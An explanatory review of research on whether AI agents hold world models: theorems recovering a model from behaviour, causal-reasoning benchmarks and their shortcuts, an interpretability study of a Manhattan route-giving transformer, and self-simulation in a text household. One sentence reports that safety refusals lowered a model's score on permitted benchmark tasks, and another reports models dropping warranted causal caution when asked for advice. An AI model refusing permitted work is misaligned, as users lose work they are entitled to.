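In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities stay fixed, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees the full state. The agent receives many different goals, each of which is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

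In this theorem δ is a failure rate: on every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome happens half the time, and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals with 101 sub-goals, the error in the agent's model is at most 0.1. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on long enough goals.

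The method again looks for a switch, this time between two incompatible goals. Suppose the delivery robot's gripper picks up the parcel in 70 percent of attempts. The robot has to make 20 attempts and either succeed more than r times or succeed at most r times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. With r = 13, the better choice is "more than 13", which has a 61 percent chance. With r = 14, it is "at most 14", which has a 58 percent chance. An observer who raises r one at a time will see the robot switch at 14, and can therefore estimate the gripper's success rate as 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, without access to the robot's network.

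An agent needs a world model only when it has to combine several steps, so agents that care only about the next moment are an exception. Suppose one button turns on a light 90 percent of the time and another does so 10 percent of the time. A short-sighted agent presses the better button, and would press the same one if the figures were 51 and 50 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals gives no useful bounds on any of the probabilities.

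The bound is also loose for rare outcomes, which for an agent that types commands may include destroying the backups. If an outcome happens once in a thousand tries, the allowed error is 0.006 for the agent that succeeds half as often as possible on goals with 101 sub-goals. That is six times the outcome's probability, so the agent's model could say the outcome never happens and still satisfy the bound.

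### Agents that are good on average

Both theorems require the agent to do well under every shift or on every goal. If it fails completely at even one goal, δ is 1, the formula divides by zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

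Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that requires only low average regret and allows the agent to choose partly at random. He calls such results selection theorems, because good performance on a family of tasks selects for a certain internal structure. His proofs turn predictions into two-way bets. If one side of a bet wins 75 percent of the time, an agent that picks the wrong side with probability w has a regret, as a share of the best possible score, of two-thirds of w. When all the bets are at least that lopsided, an agent with an average regret of 2 percent picks the wrong side at most 3 percent of the time on average.

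Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. A delivery robot in the mailroom, for example, has the same view whether or not it earlier saw a colleague walking towards the lab door. If those two histories call for confident bets in opposite directions on the door, a robot whose memory treats them alike must lose one of the bets. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes them. From simple bets, an observer can learn only whether the agent puts a probability above or below one half. To learn the probability itself, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and a series of lotteries with known odds.

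Even perfect behaviour on such tasks reveals the effects of interventions but not, in general, what would have happened otherwise, which is Pearl's third kind of question. If each of two buttons turns on a light half the time, those rates don't show whether the second would have worked on an occasion when the first failed.

The structure an agent must have also depends on what the tasks test. An agent that has only handled folders nobody needed could have an excellent record without representing the difference between those folders and important ones. The theorems therefore offer limited reassurance about a language model, because they start from a level of regret measured across a wide family of shifts or goals, and a good score on a few benchmarks doesn't establish that level.

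People may also be unable to use a recovered model. Richens and Everitt hope that people will extract interpretable causal models from capable agents, but their 2024 method requires the observer to already know the list of variables and the utility function. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to check whether plans are safe. Their 2025 method produces a table with one probability for each combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 2,000 numbers in the 20-state experiment. A folder of 30 files, each either present or deleted, has more than a billion states, even ignoring the files' contents. The 2025 theorem also does not show where in the network the information is or, as Richens and colleagues point out, whether the agent uses it to plan.

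### Causal questions in words

For language models, researchers have mostly taken the simpler route of asking them questions. But a right answer may come straight from the training text. A model can learn that "smoking" and "causes cancer" go together just as it learns any other phrase. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots", which talk about causes without understanding them. This view was still common two years later. In *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) wrote that the models lack genuine causal reasoning and often replicate reasoning steps from their training data. They argued that predicting the next word captures correlations without separating them from causes.

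To rule out parroting, a test needs questions whose answers are not in any text. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced such a test, Corr2Cause, with more than 200,000 items. Each item pairs a set of correlations with a causal claim, and the model has to judge whether the claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. Then A and B must both cause C. If C caused both of them, or A influenced B through C, A and B would normally be correlated too. But a correlation between A and B alone doesn't show which causes which.

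Early models did badly on Corr2Cause. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved five models' results by asking them a fixed series of smaller questions, one for each step of a standard algorithm for finding causes in data. The gains remained when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the claims. So the early failures were partly due to models not finding the procedure themselves, since they could follow it when given it.

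The best-known test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as having about 10,000 questions across all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph and a query, computes the right answer, and puts the question into words, using templates according to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025). Every answer is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50 percent. Some versions use nonsense words or causal links that contradict common sense, so that remembered facts don't help.

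Here is an invented question in the same style. Students' ability affects whether they get tutoring, and both ability and tutoring affect whether they pass an exam. Half of the students are strong and half are weak. Strong students pass 80 percent of the time without tutoring and 90 percent with it. Weak students pass 30 percent of the time without tutoring and 50 percent with it. Twenty percent of strong students and 80 percent of weak students get tutoring. Does tutoring increase the chance of passing?

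Comparing tutored with untutored students gives the wrong answer. Most tutored students are weak, so only 58 percent of them pass (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50), while 70 percent of the untutored students do (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30). As with the clinic's two treatments, the right comparison is between tutoring everybody and tutoring nobody, with the same mix of abilities. If everybody got tutoring, 70 percent would pass (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50), and if nobody did, 55 percent would (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30), so the answer is yes, tutoring raises the pass rate.

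One can also get this answer much more quickly by noticing that the second pass rate in the question (90) is higher than the first (80) and that the question contains the word "increase".

### High scores and short cuts

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that this short cut answers nearly all of CLadder's questions about the average effect of an action. They generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's own program and gave them to a range of models. They also trained a random forest, a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees. It saw only surface features, such as the length of the question, whether words like "increase" occurred, and which of the first two numbers was larger. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

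| Model | All questions | Average effect of an action | Collider bias | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 74.9 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7 | 99.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 81.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |
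| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |

A program that does no causal reasoning therefore beats GPT-5.5 run without reasoning. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the high scores is that the models were trained on CLadder's questions and learned its patterns. Copies of the dataset are widely available online, and they cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. They also showed that models can learn the patterns quickly. Four small open models scored between 52 and 64 percent before training on 16,000 examples and above 94 percent afterward.

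Clarke and colleagues next removed information from the questions. Without the background and the causal graph, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8 percent of the time.

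This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score does not by itself demonstrate causal reasoning, but weaker evidence about how the models reach their answers. A sensible person who saw the tutoring question without its first sentence would still correctly answer yes. If answers can be guessed from incomplete questions, a good guesser who could reason through the complete versions will also beat chance on the incomplete ones.

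The scores for individual kinds of question also suggest that the models did not simply absorb CLadder's patterns. Collider bias makes two unrelated causes of an event seem connected when someone looks only at cases where the event happened. CLadder's answers to questions about it depend only on whether the question contains a "not", and the random forest gets all of them right. A model that had learned the patterns should find these questions the easiest, yet GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 58.6 percent. On counterfactual questions in which fixed rules connect causes to effects, the random forest's surface features help it do no better than chance, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning get about 94 percent. Reasoning also raises GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, which makes sense if the written steps do some of the calculation.

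Clarke and colleagues also argue that the ability doesn't transfer. On *CounterBench* (2025), a similar set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, every OpenAI model they tested scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1 percent. It is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did equally badly. The prompt in this test asked for a one-word answer, whereas the original CounterBench experiments also used a prompt that takes a model through the analysis step by step. The result is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with a fuller prompt.

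*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that models answer CLadder questions about what is observed more accurately than questions about what an intervention would do or what would have happened otherwise. We would expect this if models used correlations to answer the harder questions. More capable models rely on correlations this way less often.

### Tests built from new material

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models have memorised popular benchmarks for finding causal graphs, including small textbook networks such as Cancer and Earthquake. It therefore recommends building tests from scientific findings published after a model's training.

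*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) instead builds each case from scratch. A program draws a causal graph, generates data from it, and has a language model write a story to match. The agent gets the story and the data and can write code to analyse them. In one story, a subsidy and the permeability of the soil determine whether farmers irrigate. Irrigation increases erosion, but permeability, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion directly. The agent has to notice that comparing irrigated fields with unirrigated ones won't isolate the effect of irrigation, even after adjusting for every recorded variable. Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the agent scores on those only if it declines to answer. These tasks leave the agent to work out more of the model of the world than CLadder's questions or planning competitions do, since those supply it.

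OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.1 percent over three runs on the tasks that Leban and colleagues mark as right or wrong. The exam had only about 34 such tasks, so Astra missed one or two per run. The next ten models scored between 66.5 and 81.4 percent, although safety refusals lowered the score of one, Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on these tasks, well below its best result on CLadder. On numerical estimates, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was slightly more accurate than Astra.

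These results make the original causal parrots argument hard to sustain for the best models. Astra cannot have read the answers to stories that did not exist when it was trained, and GPT-5.5 does as well on CLadder questions that contradict common sense (95.2 percent) as on the others. The results do not rule out Clarke and colleagues' version of the argument, in which a model learns the patterns of a question generator instead of facts about the world. CausalDS has a public generator too, so future models may learn its patterns. Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simple program trained on the same data, which would make Astra's score easier to interpret.

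The theorems suggest a stricter test, in which researchers change the situation in many ways and check whether the model's decisions change as they should. A single set of questions from one generator covers few of those changes. GPT-5.2's trouble with "hard-working" is a failure under about the smallest change possible. The evidence seems to show that the strongest models can do causal calculations, but not yet that they do so reliably enough for the theorems to apply.

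A model that can reason about causes may also fail to do so when asked for a plan. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In each scenario, two things were correlated, but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The prompts presented the scenarios either as material for academic scrutiny or as requests for practical advice. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 91.7 to 100 percent of academic trials and 6.7 to 18.3 percent of practical ones. When the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only 1 response in 200 withheld a causal conclusion.

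Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 71.4 and 100 percent of the responses became cautious again. He concludes that the models have the ability but that practical requests suppress it. But caution was the right answer in all six scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the models re-examined the evidence or simply become cautious whenever someone mentions causes. Either way, asking an agent for a plan is the kind of request that got the least caution, and few people will think to add the reminder.

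## The Manhattan taxi model: judging a world model from behaviour

If an agent is capable enough, an observer can work out its world model from its choices alone. In 2024 researchers tried something similar with a network that gave driving directions in Manhattan. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, so they concluded the network had no coherent model of the city. In September 2026 another group looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. The network does fail on some routes, but mainly because it loses track of where the taxi is.

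### Learning a city from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each route was a line of text containing a starting intersection, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N NE E", and an end marker. The researchers then trained transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the next item in the line. The networks never saw a map, so they could learn the layout only from the routes.

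One network learned from shortest routes, and another from shortest routes with random variations that imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

All three networks did well on the usual tests. For journeys outside the training data, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were valid, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Their top-ranked next turn was almost always legal. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network.

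But legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

### Tests based on the routes

The compression test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same intersection alike, as it should if it has kept track of where the taxi is. The researchers choose an intersection, a destination, and two routes of the same length that lead to the intersection. They have the network generate 30 complete continuations of the first route, then attach each one to the second route and check the probability the network gives to every turn. The network fails on that pair of routes if it gives any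 turn a probability of 1 percent or less. The random-walk network passed about half the time, and the other two passed at most a tenth of the time. When the researchers checked only the first turn of each continuation, the random-walk network scored 100 percent.

The researchers gave language models a similar test, using puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected that clue after the other.

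The detour test overrides the network's choices. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replace the network's turn with the legal turn it rates least likely, always leaving some way to reach the destination. These are the percentages of valid routes:

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
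| Shortest paths with variations | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024), Keyon Vafa said that closing 1 percent of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. That figure applies to the networks trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random walks lost little accuracy until the researchers overrode most of its turns.

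The researchers also used the network's routes to draw a map. They picked 6,400 pairs of intersections, had the network write a route for each, and gave the routes to a program that starts with the real intersections and no streets. The program follows each route turn by turn and draws the real streets it uses. If the next direction in the route is "northwest" and no real street goes northwest from that intersection, the program adds one. It considers the intersections within a set distance, such as half a mile, and draws the new street to whichever one lets the rest of the route continue for longest.

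The random-walk network's map had "northwest" streets that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. About a fifth of the network's routes were invalid. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain the map's errors, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed a turn at random in the same proportion of them. The map from these altered routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was not simply making occasional mistakes with a good map. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said that the network "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

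The comparison rules out isolated slips, but a driver with a perfect map could still produce the same strange streets by getting lost. Suppose he is at one intersection but believes he is at another, a few blocks east. He turns northwest, which is legal where he thinks he is, and plans his next turns from there. The program looks for the place that best fits those later turns, finds it to the east, and draws a "northwest" street that runs east. A random change to a valid route distorts the drawn map less, because the remaining turns still fit the real next intersection.

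### Inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network directly. Each of its 48 layers represents each step of the route as a list of 1,600 numbers. They averaged these lists over many visits to one intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is a direction in the 1,600-dimensional space that stands for that intersection. They did this for every intersection and could then locate the taxi on a new ride by finding which intersection's average was closest to the network's current numbers.

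At layer 18, this gave the right intersection 99.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was at least 90 percent for 99.6 percent of individual intersections.

The 2024 probe had already found the taxi's position in the same network, but a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to change the internal representation and see whether the output changes too.

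Beckmann and colleagues did this with an edit they call teleportation. They chose two intersections that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at the first, then subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's numbers at layer 11 and added the direction for the second. If the network uses this representation, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from the second intersection. The network made that move in 93 percent of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 percent of the time after edits with randomly chosen intersections.

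The researchers also tested whether the network's map included streets. They put one intersection's direction into the network, gave it a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's signal grew most, averaging out the rest of the input so that the result wouldn't depend on a particular route. Out of 4,516 intersections, the correct next one ranked first for 76.6 percent of the streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. In a second test, they trained a probe for each direction of travel to predict which intersection a move would lead to, including moves the taxi didn't make. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections they hadn't been trained on.

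The two street tests can give conflicting results. As a smaller network trained, its top-five score on the first test fell from 59 to 32 percent, while its score on the second rose from 72 to 83 percent. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the first test is too artificial for some networks because it supplies only one past position. They treat a high score on it as good evidence of streets but a low score as inconclusive.

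### A compass and a running position

To reach a destination, the network needs a bearing as well as knowledge of the streets. It has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Two directions in the network's internal space form a plane, and an angle in that plane represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination. The researchers could read this bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a bearing they chose, the taxi went that way.

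Without the compass, more than 99 percent of the taxi's moves were still legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 percent. A test that looked only for illegal turns would miss this fault.

The network also keeps a running record of where the taxi has been. When the researchers erased the position information from all earlier steps on rides of about 30 moves, their accuracy in decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping only the last six positions brought it back to 91.7 percent. So the network mostly updates a recent estimate of its position instead of recalculating it from the start of the ride. One mistake about position can therefore affect the next few steps, although a run of correct positions can also correct the estimate.

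### How the taxi loses its place

The directions for the 4,516 intersections overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Ninety percent of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions, and the angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other direction averages 48 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. When the signal for one intersection goes up, so do the signals for others.

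Intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar directions, which makes many mix-ups harmless. If the network confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next move will still be legal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found similar grouping in networks that play Othello. The boards they recovered from these networks were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, which they took as a sign that the networks had not learned to use the full board. In Manhattan, the grouping exists alongside an accurate map and seems to make it more robust.

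The protection fails when the signal for the true position gets weak and the background noise gets strong. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. The network almost never saw such rides in training. Its training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to reconstruct the map typically began 32 moves away. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These were 5.4 percent of the moments in their version of the test, but 57 percent of the rides that left the map left it at one of these moments.

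About a quarter of the illegal moves came when the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection whose direction overlapped with the true one's. In about another quarter, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but wrong ones were active enough to make moves from them likely. In 29 percent, the position signal had broken down so badly that the strongest wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. Another 16 percent came late in rides, after a signal had appeared that pushes the network to end the route.

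To check this explanation, the researchers took rides on which the network had the right position, weakened the position signal and added noise. The network began to make illegal moves. When they removed the noise from failing rides, the probability of an illegal move dropped sharply.

Forced detours cause trouble in a similar way. The turn the network rates least likely nearly always leads away from the destination, so repeated detours produce long, unlikely rides that are still far from the destination. A single forced turn disturbs the position signal no more than an ordinary turn.

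The compression test is also less direct than it looks. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair the network had the same, correct position at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the first part of each route fixed and moved the destination farther away, the share of pairs that passed fell from 98 to 17 percent. For the farthest destinations, a typical continuation had 85 moves, so a pair passed only if all of roughly 2,500 probabilities (30 continuations of 85 moves) cleared the threshold. Long continuations don't explain GPT-4's poor result on the seating puzzles, because that test added only one clue at a time.

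### Repairs

If the network fails mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position, supplying that position should help. After every move, the researchers added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the network's internal values at layer 11. The share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In their run of the hardest detour test, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

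This repair prevented about two thirds of the rides that left the map, but only about a quarter of the failed detours. Some detours fail for other reasons, such as stopping in the wrong place, and the reminder may have been too weak to restore the position in the worst cases. The result is strong evidence that getting lost causes many of the failures, though it doesn't explain all of them. The repair isn't a practical fix, because whoever applies it has to know where the taxi is.

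Training is a more practical place to make repairs. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained narrower networks on the same random walks, going through the data six times where the 2024 team went through it once. One of these networks also had to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move. This rewards a network for keeping a consistent record of where each move leads. Beckmann and colleagues compared these networks with the original three:

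| Network | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection read by probe | Rides with no illegal move | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrower, longer training | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
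| The same, also predicting its next state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

### Good routes and good maps

Only the networks trained on random walks have an accurate map. For the other two, the 2024 conclusion still looks largely right, although "no map" may be too strong. A different kind of probe could read the taxi's position from the shortest-path network 92 percent of the time. But when the researchers edited the position this probe found, the next move changed as intended only about 20 percent of the time. The network therefore contains much of the information about the taxi's position, but that information has far less influence on the route.

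That same network found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. A passenger making ordinary journeys would probably prefer it to the random-walk network, which wanders, and would have no reason to suspect that its map was much worse. The map's flaws show only when something forces the taxi off its route. A good track record can therefore be weak evidence of how a model will perform in new conditions.

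An accurate map doesn't guarantee a good route either. The intersection maps decoded from the original random-walk network and the narrower one are almost equally accurate, yet the narrower network completes 14 percentage points more detours, a difference the maps alone would not have predicted. In the map-drawing test, the narrower network had the wrong position on 0.56 percent of steps, compared with 1.52 percent for the original.

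An agent's poor performance also does not prove that it lacks a world model. The theorems about capable agents do not imply this, and the random-walk network has a world model and still fails. A map drawn from an unreliable agent's choices may therefore mix what the agent has learned with the mistakes it makes in using it.

A network may also fail to apply what it has learned to a new kind of question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Beckmann and colleagues tested the Manhattan map only on giving directions, so nobody knows whether the network could use it for other tasks, such as judging which closed street would cut off a neighbourhood.

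### Beyond one city

Manhattan is easy to study this way because it has a fixed number of intersections, and going north from a given one always leads to the same place. The network is also small next to today's leading language models, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Researchers have found internal signs of planning in those larger models too, but they haven't found a complete map of a world to compare with the real one.

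This method is hard to extend mainly because the researchers already had the answer. They knew the true position at every step of every ride, which let them find a direction for each intersection, and they had a street map showing which moves were legal. An agent working on an office network might represent which files are backups and who depends on them, but nobody has a full list of such facts to look for. The researchers also needed access to the neural network's internal numbers, which companies usually keep private for their strongest models.

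Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, avoided the second problem by having language-model agents write down their understanding of the situation after every step. In three simulated tasks, this written account usually became wrong before the agent took its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. That suggests language-model agents can also lose track of their situation before they visibly fail. But Song and Cai could detect these errors only because their simulator kept an exact record of the true state.

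For the taxi, a validator with the street map is a much simpler way to check a route than looking inside the network.

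## A household agent that predicts the results of its own actions

Song and Cai had agents write down their understanding of the current situation. Other agents write down a prediction of what an action will do before taking it, which researchers call a self-simulation. In a simulated household, self-simulation hardly improved single choices, even though it seems to supply what plans in ordinary language lack, an account of what each action will change. The weakest of the three models tested described most impossible actions as if they had worked. One of the three still finished more tasks with self-simulation, apparently because the predictions brought up information it already had.

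### Looking ahead before acting

An agent on a real website can't try every button and then go back, because one of the buttons may place an order. A lookahead agent tries the buttons in imagination first. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a well-known one called WebDreamer, which repeats four steps:

1. The model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
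2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. It rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several ratings.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, the agent compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

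With GPT-4o as the model, lookahead raised the success rate from 26 to 37 percent on 100 tasks on live websites, from 20.2 to 25 percent on a second set of live tasks, and from 17.6 to 23.6 percent on private copies of websites. On the copies, an agent that actually tried several routes and backtracked did slightly better (26.2 percent), but it took over four times as long and could backtrack only by resetting the site.

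Gu and colleagues credited these gains to the model's knowledge of how websites behave. When they removed the imagined results and had the model score the actions alone, the agent did only slightly better than one with no lookahead. But this change also removed the text describing each action, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the predictions had to be accurate.

Looking further ahead gave worse results, though they were still better than with no lookahead. When the model predicted two or three steps, it tended to choose follow-up actions that would have helped with the task but weren't available on the page it had predicted. This made all the predicted futures look fairly good, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

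### The garbage can

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether the content of the predictions matters. The tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "take mug 1 from countertop 1" and reads a line of text in reply. If a command is impossible, the reply is "Nothing happens." ALFWorld's rules are written in PDDL, so a classical planner can identify the best action by working out how many steps would remain after each one.

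In one game, the agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It is standing at garbage can 1 and has just seen the CD there. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rates each possible action from 1 to 9. It gives 7.34 to taking the CD, which is the best action. Its score for going to garbage can 1, where it already is, depends on what it reads about that action:

| Note about going to garbage can 1 | Score |
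|---|---|
| None | 6.82 |
| Llama's own prediction: it arrives and sees the CD | 7.47 |
| The true result: "Nothing happens." | 5.04 |

Llama correctly chooses to take the CD when it has no notes, but ranks a useless move higher when given its own predictions. It predicts that the move will let it find what it is looking for, and misses the rule that an agent can't go to the place where it already is.

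### True, false and irrelevant notes

The full experiment used 1,590 such decisions from 267 games. To get varied situations, the researchers had the planner play each game and replaced about a quarter of its moves with random ones. Each decision had four options: the planner's choice, two other possible actions, and one action that was impossible at that moment. Guessing would pick the best option about 26 percent of the time.

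The researchers then changed only the note beside each option. Besides Llama, they tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. These are the percentages of decisions in which each model chose the best action:

| Note beside each option | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text of the same length as the prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
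| **The model's own prediction** | **66.5** | **85.2** | **85.3** |
| Its prediction for a different option | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True result of a different option | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| True result with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| True result with newly seen objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| **True result** | **78.7** | **93.8** | **93.3** |

The generic text tested whether any note at all would help, and it didn't. True results raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and swapped or misplaced ones lowered it by 7.5 to 11.5, so the notes did affect the models' choices. But the models' own predictions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

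### Why the predictions add so little

Llama's predictions are often wrong about whether an action will work. It predicted success for 86 percent of the impossible actions, including every move to the agent's current location and 95 percent of attempts to put down an object the agent wasn't holding. Its predictions mostly described what the action is for.

Qwen and Gemma made this mistake with only 25 and 27 percent of the impossible actions, yet their predictions didn't help either. Chen and Chen found that these predictions mostly repeated information the models were already using. Even without notes, the two models chose an impossible action in fewer than 4 percent of decisions. The predictions were also least reliable where the models most needed them, identifying the failure more than 80 percent of the time when the model already ranked the impossible action last, but 62 percent of the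 time when it didn't.

All three models were also poor at predicting which objects the agent would find, which matters because the best action in 572 of the decisions was to look somewhere new. Supplying the true results improved those choices by 18 to 21 points, but a model can't determine what is in a closed drawer through more reasoning.

Outside information helped Llama, whose accuracy rose by 5 points when it read Qwen's predictions. But Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by 2.5 and 3.3 points. The researchers also asked each model to check an action's preconditions before predicting its result. This cut Llama's false successes from 86 to 32 percent, but Llama then predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked, and its choices did not improve.

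### More finished tasks

The researchers also had Qwen and Gemma play 134 whole games of up to 40 steps, in which the models proposed their own actions. The results look quite different:

| How the agent chooses | Games won, Qwen | Games won, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its first proposal, no scoring | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Scores several proposals, no notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Notes on what each action is meant to achieve | 86.6% | 73.9% |
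| Notes on what it last saw at each destination | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| **Notes with its own predictions** | **90.3%** | **76.9%** |
| Notes with the true results | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Self-simulation raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, about as much as giving it the true results did. But when Qwen predicted that the object it needed was somewhere new and went to look, the object was there only 32 percent of the time.

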